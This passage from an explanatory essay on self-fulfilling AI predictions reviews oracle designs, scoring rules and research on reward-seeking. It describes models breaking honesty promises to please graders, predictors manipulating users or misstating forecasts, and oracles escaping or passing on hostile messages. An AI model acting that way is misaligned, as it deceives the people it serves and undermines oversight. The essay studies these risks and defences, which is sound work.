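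The simulation is crude, and Krueger and colleagues designed it so that its recommenders were bound to influence users. Still, it gives evidence that a change in the training procedure can increase that influence. The small tests give stronger evidence for the narrow point that a procedure can select learners that exploit their influence even though they contain no planner and no model of themselves. The firm that tested ten recommendation models on real users and kept the best one was selecting in this way. It could have avoided this by comparing the models on old records, where influencing users can't improve a model's score.

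### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019 the researcher Abram Demski published a short story in which a company's staff argue about whether its prediction machine, the Predict-O-Matic, will manipulate the world. An intern worries that several answers could each make themselves true, so the machine will have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs to be more like what happened, which is different from pursuing a reward, and that it might just as well keep changing its answers forever as settle on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing events other traders don't expect. Demski later said he was unsure himself and that the ending was partly meant to show that none of the characters had got it right.

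The mathematician's point is close to the distinction between the two gradients, and it holds for a predictor that learns by ordinary updates. The economist's point applies only if the machine contains parts that compete for influence and can act on the world to gain it. Gradient descent might produce such parts, but it isn't guaranteed to.

John Maxwell replied that a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. The Predict-O-Matic's model of the world might include a box on a desk that makes good predictions, but the machine would have no special awareness that it was that box. It would need extra functionality to look for an answer that stays true once published. One reader objected that if developers trained the machine on the results of its live predictions, they would select for versions that found self-fulfilling answers. Maxwell agreed this could happen but thought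 such training was closer to reinforcement learning. The two gradients show that whether it happens depends on the update rule. Developers select for influence if they make random changes and keep those that improve the score, but not if they use ordinary gradient updates on the same outcomes.

Maxwell had offered $100 for a clear account of how a machine without self-awareness could go wrong. In the winning entry, the machine has come to believe that the box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. When asked whether someone's digital records will survive, it works out which self-consistent answer would lead to the most paperclips, predicts that the box will give that answer, and so gives it. Its answers therefore make the belief true, even though the machine has no interest in paperclips. The entry doesn't explain why a machine would form such an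 odd belief.

In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell conceded the larger point and described three more ways for such a machine to reach self-consistent answers. In the simplest, people keep asking the same question, and the machine takes into account how they reacted to its last answer. Its answers may then converge, as the forecasts of default did when the bank kept retraining its model.

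With limited computing power, the machine could also model itself as a machine that models itself, and so on. If the innermost simulation crashes, each level above it revises the forecast in turn, and the forecasts may approach a self-consistent answer, much like those of the oracle that starts by assuming it will print a blank page.

The third way requires only that the machine believe some predictor is always right. Suppose the machine forecasts by generating a million stories about the future and discarding the implausible ones. In each story, an important person consults a famously accurate oracle and acts on what it says. The machine discards the stories in which the oracle is wrong, because such an accurate oracle is unlikely to make a mistake. All the remaining stories contain a prophecy that came true after somebody acted on it. The oracle could be a different machine, so keeping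 the machine ignorant of its own existence would not prevent this. Maxwell wasn't sure this would happen, because changing a story to make the prophecy correct might make it less plausible in other ways.

These cases show that a predictor can make self-fulfilling predictions without being self-aware. They don't support premise 3, though, because in each case the machine picks an answer because it is consistent or plausible and never compares answers by score. Maxwell suggested asking the machine what would happen if people ignored its predictions and those of any other very accurate predictor.

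### Do general abilities bring goals with them?

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a more direct argument that a very capable predictor would pursue accuracy, even if its developers trained it only on past data. The paper uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that pursues its objective like a maximizer of expected utility and considers every available way to achieve it. If such a system's objective were to predict what a camera will record, it could take control of the camera and feed it a blank image forever.

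The post accepts that a predictor never gets the chance to manipulate anyone during training. It argues that general abilities develop because they improve predictions. Long before a predictor could escape from its computer, it would be making thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to examine, which calculations to run first and when to stop. Training would have shaped all these decisions to serve accuracy. When the predictor becomes able to do something new, such as taking over more hardware, it would naturally generalize by using that ability for accuracy too. The post presents this as a default assumption and doesn't claim to be confident in it.

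A commenter objected that gradient descent has to reach such a system through many imperfect versions. An imperfect version will sometimes mistake a training question for a live one and distort its answer to influence events. Since the answer can't influence anything in training, the distortion will only make it less accurate, and the next update will weaken whatever caused the distortion. Larger distortions get larger corrections. If the true chance is 40%, a predictor that says 35% adds only 0.0025 to its expected Brier loss, but one that says 0% adds 0.16. Training would therefore correct the most harmful distortions most strongly.

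The post's author replied that a predictor might not behave differently until it was clever enough to tell training from use, and by then it would make no such mistakes. This is possible, and telling the two apart might be easy if the training questions are all about events long over. But the commenter also objected that a predictor that works perfectly in training and then crashes, or displays a picture of a paperclip, would get the same low loss. Nobody expects training to produce those predictors, so a hidden consequentialist's low loss is not a reason to expect one either.

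The commenter has the stronger argument. The post relies on the predictor's internal decisions serving accuracy, but training can make them do so without giving the predictor accuracy as an aim, just as it made the game-playing agent run to the right. The post's argument needs evidence that trained systems come to pursue the thing that scores them, and some appeared in 2026.

### Models that pursue their grader's approval

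Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied what they call reward-seeking, in which a model has some representation of its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to do what its developers want behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

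They therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards one thing while the developers or users prefer another, and the other set implied the reverse. They gave both copies the same task and compared the results. They avoided stating the grader's supposed preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognise it as a test.

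The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor that it will be honest, but can finish the work only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they implied that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did little to make it more dishonest. The experiment mainly showed that it would usually keep its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty.

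Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, such as whether to use double quotes. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

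Some theoretical work tries to explain why such tendencies spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In a small simulated system, a trait that correlated with reward became more common even though the reward function never mentioned it, and a trait with a negative correlation became rarer. A trait could not spread if none of the system's answers displayed it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more reinforcement learning, because aiming for whatever the grader scores highly works in many environments. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training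 lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

The Price equation's account fits the difference between training a predictor on past data and training it by trial and error. On past data, an answer that departs from the truth to influence events loses accuracy and gains nothing, so the tendency to give such answers correlates negatively with reward. If a system learns by trial and error from outcomes that its answers affected, the correlation can be positive, and the tendency should spread once some answers show it.

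The findings about o3 don't carry over directly to a system trained only to predict. Reinforcement learning compares actions a model might take and strengthens those that score well, so a model that works out what its grader rewards has an advantage. When a model learns to predict existing text, the text already contains the right answer. Knowing how the grader works doesn't improve a good estimate of the next word, and by the simplicity argument, training is unlikely to teach the model to use that knowledge.

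The findings matter more for forecasters that developers train partly by reinforcement learning. Suppose a language model reasons in words, states a probability, and receives a reward based on the Brier score. If all the questions concern past events, influencing outcomes never increases its reward. But the model could still learn a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. If it later believed that the same score would be used to grade its published forecasts, that habit would lead it to count their effects, making premise 3 true of it. The experiments on honesty and coding style make this generalization more plausible but do not show that it happens.

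The method of Højmark and colleagues could test whether a trained forecaster counts its own influence. Researchers could train one copy of a forecaster on documents implying that a newspaper prints its forecasts and that drivers react as they do in the petrol town, and another on documents implying that the forecasts stay sealed until after the weekend. If the forecasts are sealed, every kind of predictor should give 30%. If they are published, a blind predictor would still give 30%, one that looks for a self-consistent answer would give 40%, and one that maximizes its score would give 0%.

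## Oracle designs that remove the reward for influence

Developers may not be able to tell whether training has given them a score-maximizing predictor. They could assume that it has, and change the grading so that influencing events no longer improves the score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes more than premise 3 of the influence argument requires. It supposes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it cares only about reward, and that at least one answer it could give would persuade people to release it, after which it could collect the maximum reward. This oracle would give that answer if it were graded in the ordinary way.

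### Grading only the answers nobody reads

Their first design is the counterfactual oracle, which works like this:

1. People ask a question that an automatic system can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. A random draw, with a small probability, hides the answer for good. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
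4. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
5. If the draw does hide the answer, the automatic system waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose the newspaper in the petrol town withholds its AI's forecast on 5% of weekends and grades only those forecasts. On such weekends the chance of a shortage is 30% whatever the AI wrote, so its expected loss is

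0.05 × [0.21 + (p − 0.3)²].

This loss is lowest at the baseline forecast of 30%. A forecast of 0%, which scores best under ordinary grading, adds 0.09 to the loss on the withheld weekends and gains nothing on the others. A message that persuades people to release the oracle fails for the same reason. It works only if somebody reads it, and by then the oracle has already received a score of zero.

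The design also works with training by trial and error, which normally rewards influence. On the graded weekends the outcome doesn't depend on the prediction, so the influence term in the gradient is zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. With the forecast hidden, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. With the forecast public, each earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts did not. For a company with a baseline of 6, it forecast 6 and the company then earned 7.8. (The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5.)

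So most answers people read are wrong about what happens next, if readers respond to them at all. This is an advantage for some purposes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating. In the sandbag example, the town's flood risk is lower after the baseline forecast (32%) than after the self-consistent one (50%).

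People must also choose questions whose answers can be graded even when hidden. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, for example, they have to try the treatment even when they can't see the oracle's answer. In *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 in 2019 for questions that would be both safe and useful under such restrictions. One entry would have the oracle predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. If the answer was hidden, a program would compare it with the posts that readers had rated highest.

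### A short list of answers

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people read and grade every answer, but the oracle can choose only from a list of answers that its developers consider safe. The developers might estimate the length of the shortest message that could do serious harm and allow only shorter ones. A choice among 32 answers carries five bits of information, while the fourteen-digit profit forecast that spelled out SUPERINT would need about 47.

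This makes it hard for an oracle to persuade people to release it, but it can still steer events by choosing among the permitted answers. If the newspaper's AI could print only multiples of ten percent, the score-maximizing forecast would still be 0%. Even a yes-or-no answer could start the war between the two governments that mobilise when the oracle considers war likely.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same once the oracle has given it. Suppose an oracle has to name the share that will rise most this week. Without a recommendation, the best share would rise by 8% and the second best by 5%. If a recommendation adds two points, naming the second share lifts its rise only to 7%, so the oracle does better by naming the first. If a recommendation adds four points, naming the second share lifts its rise to 9%, above the first share's 8%. Either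 answer would then be correct, and the oracle's choice would decide which share rose most.

Using several oracles with short lists can also be riskier than using one. To choose among 1,024 answers, developers might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If the developers can't grade the first half before they see the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that tries to maximize its total reward over many questions could also spread such a message across its answers, so the design works only if the oracle tries to maximize its reward for the current question alone.

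### Four oracles on one problem

In 2019 Armstrong simplified both designs and compared them with two others on a single problem. At each step an oracle predicts a number x between −5 and 5, an outcome y follows, and the loss is (x − y)². The average outcome depends on the prediction:

- 2x + 2 if x is −1 or less
- x + 1 if x is between −1 and 1
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 if x is 1 or more.

There are two self-consistent predictions, −2 and 4. Outcomes vary around their average, with a standard deviation of 0 for predictions below −2.5 and 1 for predictions from −2.5 to 1. Above 1, the standard deviation equals the prediction. The expected loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the average outcome, plus the square of the standard deviation. It is 0 + 1 = 1 at −2 and 0 + 16 = 16 at 4. Armstrong also set the loss to zero in a tiny region around 2.5, to represent an answer that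 hacks the set-up or tricks the people running it.

| Oracle | How it picks x | Where it ended | Expected loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deluded" | Averages all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries 11 whole numbers, keeps the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Tries 101 values, keeps the best | 2.5, the cheat | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Averages outcomes from hidden turns | 1 | 1 if hidden, 2 if read |

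The low-bandwidth oracle failed to find the cheat only because 2.5 was not on its list. The counterfactual oracle's prediction was hidden on a tenth of the turns, and hiding it had the same effect on the world as announcing 0. The average outcome on those turns is 0 + 1 = 1, so the oracle learned to predict 1. When people read that prediction, the average outcome is 2.

The deluded oracle and the counterfactual oracle both average past outcomes, without comparing predictions by their loss, and differ only in which outcomes they count. The deluded oracle did badly even though it was not optimizing for influence. In almost a third of the runs, its predictions fell to the lower limit, and without that limit they would have kept falling forever.

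Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether the counterfactual design needed a utility function or could use a simple sequence predictor instead. Armstrong answered that a sequence predictor would do. The predictor reads a history of observations and predictions in which a special mark follows every erasure. To answer a new question, it adds the mark to the history and predicts what would come next. Since nobody reads an erased answer, the prediction cannot affect what it describes, and there is no self-consistent answer to search for. People can also run the predictor without the mark and compare the two results to estimate how much publishing the answer would change the outcome.

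Hiding the answers therefore helps even if the oracle isn't a maximizer, although the argument that it would seek influence assumes that it is. If the oracle maximizes its score, hiding its answers removes its reason to steer events. A plain predictor has no such reason, but hiding its answers still settles that it is predicting what will happen if nobody sees them. In the bank example, it would give the baseline instead of whichever of 10%, 60% and 90% its calculations happened to reach.

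### What hidden answers cost

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* equates the design with a fairly ordinary way of training. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes a similar method, in which developers wait until the system has handled a case, then decide at random whether to train on it. Unlike training on past data, this prevents the system from behaving well on the training cases and badly on the rest, provided it can't predict which cases will be chosen.

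This design makes learning slow. To estimate the petrol town's baseline with a standard error of five percentage points, the newspaper needs about 84 weekends without a forecast, which takes about 16 years if it withholds one forecast in ten. An oracle that answers many similar questions would learn faster, and participants in the discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* suggested training it on past data first and using the hidden answers only to keep it up to date. They also noticed that a learner could learn the wrong thing from the original reward if it treats the zeros for public answers as ordinary grades, so it would be better to skip those answers in training.

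Hiding an answer can also do harm. Whenever the sandbag town withholds its flood forecast, the flood risk stays at 80%. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version where the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses to plan its answer. People could then read every real answer, but they would depend on the oracle's model of what happens when nobody reads them.

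*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* raises the objection that the design only shifts the risk of manipulation from people to the automatic grader. People can't be manipulated by an answer they never see, but a superintelligent oracle might find an answer that corrupts the grader, and nobody would notice because nobody is allowed to look at the answer. This worry seems manageable when the answer is a single number, since the grader only has to subtract one number from another. It is more serious when a complicated program has to judge how similar two long texts are, as in the forum entry.

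Another participant pointed out that an oracle might want later copies of itself to do well, which would give it a reason to escape even if escaping couldn't increase its present reward. Changing the grades removes the reward for influence on the present question, but it doesn't ensure that the oracle cares only about that reward. An oracle with another goal could still pursue it through the answers people read.

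### Asking again, and asking another oracle

When a random draw hides an oracle's answer, people who need it may ask a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If the newspaper always replaces a hidden forecast with a new one, it prints a forecast every weekend and the 30% baseline never occurs. When the replacement forecast is r, the chance of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.5r, so a predictor that gives the same answer both times is right only at 40%.

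*Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that operators could easily do this by accident, by rephrasing a question or splitting it into parts. The reward for influence can also return if developers run several versions of the AI and keep the one with the lowest loss. A version that says 0% both times now has an expected loss of 0.20, while one that says 40% has 0.24.

A second oracle in somebody else's hands causes a similar problem. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* imagines that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world where its own answer is hidden but the other's is public. Numbers from the petrol town show how little of the baseline survives. Suppose two newspapers each withhold 5% of their forecasts, independently, and drivers respond to the average of whatever is in print. When one paper withholds its forecast,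 the other has printed one 95% of the time. If both oracles forecast p, accuracy on the withheld weekends requires

p = 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.5p),

which gives about 39%, almost the self-consistent 40%. The papers could restore the 30% answer by withholding both forecasts on the same weekends, but this would need an agreement among everyone who runs an influential oracle. The alternative is to ask about a world without any such oracles, which is harder to train for and less like the real one.

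In this example, neither oracle gains by distorting its forecast, because its own hidden answer has no effect and it can't change the other oracle's answer. They reach a self-consistent answer without steering the outcome. When several answers are self-consistent, as in the bank example, they might settle on a bad one.

A participant in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* gave an extreme example of this. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, and both sets of numbers encode the same hostile AI. Once somebody runs the AI, it manipulates markets and harvests until they match the forecasts. If the crop forecast is hidden, the share forecast still releases the AI, so the crop forecast comes true anyway. The participant thought that making the oracles myopic would not prevent this. That seems right, since each forecast is the best answer to its own question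 once the other exists. But these forecasts are only one of many consistent pairs, and the example gives no reason why two oracles would arrive at this one.

A single oracle could also pass on a hostile message. One entry in *Contest* would ask an oracle to predict the most useful message that people would write to their past selves a week later if its answer stayed hidden. Its author recognized that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it would write the message, and the oracle would deliver it to a world where the takeover had not yet happened. A chain of such messages could reach back from decades in the future. The discussion produced a partial remedy, which is to stop using oracles for a week whenever the draw hides a one-week forecast. That would break the chain and also stop people from asking the same question again.

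### Choosing between actions

People often consult a forecaster to decide what to do. If they ask how each available action would turn out, the forecaster can gain by understating how well the best one would go, because nobody tests the forecast for an action not taken. The doctor with two treatments is an example.

Suppose project A succeeds 60% of the time and project B succeeds 5% of the time, and a manager starts whichever has the better forecast. If both forecasts are accurate, the manager starts A and the predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.24. If the predictor instead forecasts a 4% chance of success for A and keeps the accurate 5% forecast for B, the manager starts B and the expected loss is 0.0475. The false forecast reduces the predictor's expected loss by about four fifths, but it also lowers the manager's chance of success from 60% to 5%.

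*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the predictor gives a single number, it scores best by predicting exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. If it gives a forecast for each option, it scores best by claiming that the extra care would raise the risk above 90%. In both cases, the patients don't get the extra care, and 90% of them die.

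Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single forecaster when the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, even though the decision-maker prefers success. A forecaster who honestly reports a 5% chance of success therefore has the same expected score as one who honestly reports 95%, and both have a higher expected score than one who honestly reports 60%. A rule could include the preference for success, but then developers would have to specify how good every outcome is, and oracles were attractive because they avoided that task.

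A decision-maker can avoid this result by choosing at random. Suppose the manager starts the better-looking project 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and divides the predictor's loss by the probability of the project that was started. The predictor's expected loss is then the sum of its losses on both forecasts, whichever project looks better, so it does best by forecasting both honestly. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the manager must sometimes take the worse-looking action, and that scores vary more as that action's probability shrinks. In this example, a loss on the unlikely project is multiplied by 100. The paper proposes scoring experts on observable proxies for the consequences instead, so that their scores no longer depend on which action was taken. Few people would let a random draw choose an action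 that might be catastrophic, and a predictor that expected them to back out could lie about that action without penalty.

Prediction markets have a similar problem when they are used to make decisions. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes it as hard to make real decisions through mechanisms like these. It cites Othman and Sandholm's finding that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may profit by causing the worse option to win.

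### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and grade each against the others. With two predictors, each one's score is the other's loss minus its own. If they forecast p₁ and p₂ for the chosen action, and the true probability is q, the first predictor's expected score under the Brier rule is

[q(1 − q) + (p₂ − q)²] − [q(1 − q) + (p₁ − q)²] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

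The event's uncertainty has cancelled out. A more predictable action would help both predictors equally, so neither gains by pushing the manager towards it.

The manager also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main theorem, the manager believes the more optimistic forecast for each action. If both predictors understate project A at 4%, the manager starts B and both score zero. But either could switch to the honest 60%, which would get A started and score 0.56², or about 0.31, at the other's expense. If both instead claim that B succeeds 70% of the time, the manager starts B, and either could gain 0.65², or about 0.42, by switching to the honest 5%, because the other's exaggeration still gets B started. Neither joint lie is an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The theorem is that in every equilibrium, the manager takes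 the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may be inaccurate, but the predictors gain nothing from lying about them.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scoring of this kind can do this, so the incentive to be honest is unlikely to arise by accident. The method is still practical when there are many options. The manager can split them into two halves, ask for forecasts of what would follow from choosing within each half, keep the better half and repeat, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options. However, the options have to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a forecast can still influence which dish they order.

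The same scoring helps with a single public forecast. Suppose the petrol town's newspaper prints one predictor's forecast p, and a second predictor sees it and then submits a sealed forecast. The second does best by submitting the true chance, f(p). The first then scores −(p − f(p))², which is highest when p is the self-consistent 40%. Boeken and colleagues needed repeated events to estimate this squared error, but a well-informed second predictor makes the repetition unnecessary. If several answers are self-consistent, neither this score nor their method determines which one the first predictor gives.

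Hudson tested the conditional version in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences favored the actions with the best forecasts. Training deliberately followed the full gradient, including each forecast's effect on the user's choice. Without competition, the predictors became the most accurate about the actions the user chose, because they steered the user toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept rising.

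In one competitive version, the predictor competed against an identical copy of itself. The two always scored the same, so changing the user's choice never changed the difference between their scores, and the influence term disappeared. A second version made the copies differ slightly by randomly switching off parts of the network. In another experiment, with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the user, this second version removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training that ignored the effect of forecasts on the choice. The results held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or added more predictors. They show that the remedy works on small networks whose training rewards influence by design, a setting very different from that of a capable forecaster dealing with real people.

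The theorems also assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose the second predictor knows nothing and forecasts 50% for both projects, and the manager averages the two predictors' forecasts. Hudson shows that averaging is also safe when both predictors are fully informed, but here the ignorant predictor's loss is 0.25 whatever happens, so comparing the two losses no longer removes the reward for influence. If the informed predictor is honest, the manager starts A and the informed predictor scores 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. If it instead claims 4% for A, the averages are 27% for A and 27.5% for B, so the manager starts B and the informed predictor scores 0.25 − 0.0475 = 0.2025.

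Two copies of one model would have the same information, but each copy would have to treat the other's forecast as fixed. If they reasoned that identical copies always answer alike, they would expect to score zero whatever they said, and would lose the incentive to be honest. Developers could instead reward one predictor for recommending an action that turns out well and the other for forecasting what that action will lead to. This works even if the two have different information, but it rewards the first predictor for outcomes in the world, and its developers have to decide which outcomes to reward.

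## Predictive models that are told what to assume

Large language models answer questions, but developers first train them to continue text that people have written. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked what people could safely do with a very capable model of this kind if it did nothing but predict. They still worry about self-fulfilling predictions, but they give more space to the danger that a model with no aims of its own might accurately predict, and then output, what a dangerous AI would write.

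### The camera and the world behind it

Their account starts with a security camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A program that predicts the camera's next images has to keep track of hidden states of the world, which are things the images don't show, such as whether a thief is in the corridor. The program also has to model the camera itself, because the thief might take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens. It predicts only what the camera will show, so it may predict a picture of a diamond whether or not the diamond is still there.

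For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training data. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it. To predict the resulting text well, the model needs some representation of the world the text came from.

Conditioning means giving the model observations to take as true. The model infers which hidden states probably produced them, then predicts what the camera would show next. It can also infer earlier states from later observations. If it is told that somebody will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it can infer that the treasure is almost certainly there today. Users might give the model an observation of a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation from a year later. To answer, the model would have to work out what the researcher did in between.

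Users can give the model only observations, not facts. They can tell it that the camera shows the diamond in the vault, but not that the diamond is there. Hubinger and colleagues encountered a similar limit when they gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution, which is a fair prediction of what a document with that title would contain. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The added words changed which document the model was predicting but gave no assurance that the solution would work.

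The picture also assumes that the model is myopic, meaning that it never gives a worse prediction now to make later ones easier. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. This assumption rules out the accuracy-as-goal argument by definition, so whether the argument applies to a real model depends on whether training produces a model that is myopic in this sense.

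### Other things a language model might be

Hubinger and colleagues list nine possible internal structures for a language model. They set aside four that they expect to stop working well as models improve, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent that pursues a stand-in for prediction, such as good grammar. The other five differ in what they keep track of and how they turn it into an output.

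| Structure | What it tracks | How it picks its output |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-minimizing agent | What the training set contains, assuming that it is in training | Takes the output with the lowest cross-entropy loss |
| Long-run accuracy agent | The prompts it will receive over a long period, and their correct continuations | Takes the outputs with the best total accuracy, even if some are poor |
| Deceptive agent | Its own goal, such as the number of paperclips in the world | Takes whatever output serves that goal, and predicts well in training so that training will not change it |
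| General inductor | Every data stream that might be the source of its text | Weighs the predictions for each stream by how likely that stream is to be the source |
| Predictive model | One physical procedure for collecting text | Gives the most likely next observation |

The long-run accuracy agent is the machine that the accuracy-as-goal argument describes. The loss-minimizing agent is close to the one in the influence argument, but it assumes that it is in training. Its answers can't change training text that already exists, so it would gain from influence only if it expected developers to train it on later text that its answers had affected.

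Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is easier to train into a model than almost any other goal. They argue that once a model has a good representation of the world, training must add almost no information to specify "minimize the loss on the next piece of text". Specifying "satisfy human preferences" takes much more, because training has to settle which facts about people count as their preferences.

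The simplicity of the developers' goal affects whether training favors a deceptive agent. Such an agent can work out what its developers want during training and act accordingly, so the only goal it needs built in is its own, which could be very simple. This gives it an advantage if the developers' goal is complicated and training tends to find simple solutions. The advantage mostly disappears if the developers' goal is as simple as prediction. A simple goal also helps if the order in which a model learns things matters more than simplicity. The danger then is that the model learns a rough version of the goal and comes to understand its training well enough to protect that version before training can correct it. A simple goal leaves less time for this to happen.

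Hubinger and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. A predictive model has to specify its camera as well as its goal, including what the camera would record in circumstances unlike any in the training data. The simplest option is to specify no particular camera and consider every possible source of the data, as the general inductor does. But one possible source is a simulation run by some future AI. A model that gave this possibility enough weight might predict whatever that AI would make happen next in the simulation, which would let the AI control the model's answers. Hubinger and colleagues call this "anthropic capture". A fixed physical camera avoids the problem but takes more information to specify, while a deceptive agent can work out during training which camera to imitate. Whether the predictive model or the deceptive agent is simpler overall depends on how complicated the camera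 is compared with the agent's goal. To keep the camera simple, they suggest making the collection of training data as straightforward as possible.

The simplicity argument also compares only prediction with deception, and barely addresses the two agents at the top of the table. This weakness matters more for the influence argument. Choosing the output with the lowest loss takes about as few words to describe as giving the most likely observation, and Hubinger and colleagues treat such differences as minor. Their argument is therefore a reason to expect a model aimed at prediction, but gives no reason to expect that the model ignores its own influence. The argument that comparing possible answers is an extra step with no benefit on past data casts more doubt on premise 3.

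They also have to allow for the planning ability that a good predictor of people needs. People plan years ahead, so a model that predicts them must have some ability to plan long-term, and further training could lead the model to use that ability in its own choices. They claim only that prediction presents the easiest problem of this kind they know of.

### When the predicted world contains predictors

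Even a purely predictive model would run into self-reference. To predict next year's newspapers, it has to predict the AI forecasts they will print and how readers will respond. Some of those forecasts may be its own, and others may come from models that are trying to predict it. This happens even if the model has no goal of influencing the world, because the forecasts are part of the world it describes.

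What the model does then depends on how it generalizes, because its own predictions never affected anything in its training data. The data do include people who account for the effects of their own forecasts, so the model could learn to reason this way by imitation.

The model might cut the recursion off. Suppose it is predicting what the newspaper will print as the chance of a run on the bank, when depositors react to the printed figure. It could simulate a forecaster that simulates a forecaster, and so on for three levels, with a guess at the bottom. If the guess is 50%, the reaction function turns it into 47.6%, then 44.6%, then 41%. If the guess is 70%, the result after three levels is 76%. Neither answer is self-consistent, and more levels would move the first towards 10% and the second towards 90%. Hubinger and colleagues don't consider this necessarily dangerous, but they find it worrying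 that nobody knows where the guess would come from.

They are more concerned about a model that chooses its prediction to affect the outcome. A myopic model that maximized its accuracy would have an incentive to make the world more predictable, and the most predictable worlds are not generally good ones. For example, they note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. But in a footnote they say that "we are not assuming that models will generally try to maximize predictive accuracy". They consider this one plausible thing a model might do, and they mention it partly to show that even maximizing accuracy isn't safe, though maximizing some unknown quantity seems worse. This is a much weaker claim than premise 3.

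Their discussion blurs the distinction between avoiding a false answer and comparing possible outcomes by their scores. Their main example of manipulation is a model that solves for a self-consistent prediction, such as a forecast that a share price will fall, where the forecast itself causes the sales that lower the price. Such a model may only be avoiding a false answer.

One hope is that people will drop plans an oracle expects to end badly. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the predicted future then only has to look good, so a model might search for futures that are highly predictable and merely appeal to the people reading the predictions. They are right that people are poor judges of complicated events far in the future, but the same distinction limits their reply, because it applies only if the model is searching for predictability.

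### Taking the predictor out of the picture

Hubinger and colleagues consider three ways to keep a model's influence out of its predictions. The most direct is to have it predict a world where nobody reads its answers. But people rarely build a powerful forecaster and then ignore it, so a model told to assume this might infer a strange explanation, such as that a hostile AI has already taken over. It would be better to have the model assume that people had promised to ignore the answer if a certain random number came up, as with the counterfactual oracle, and that it did.

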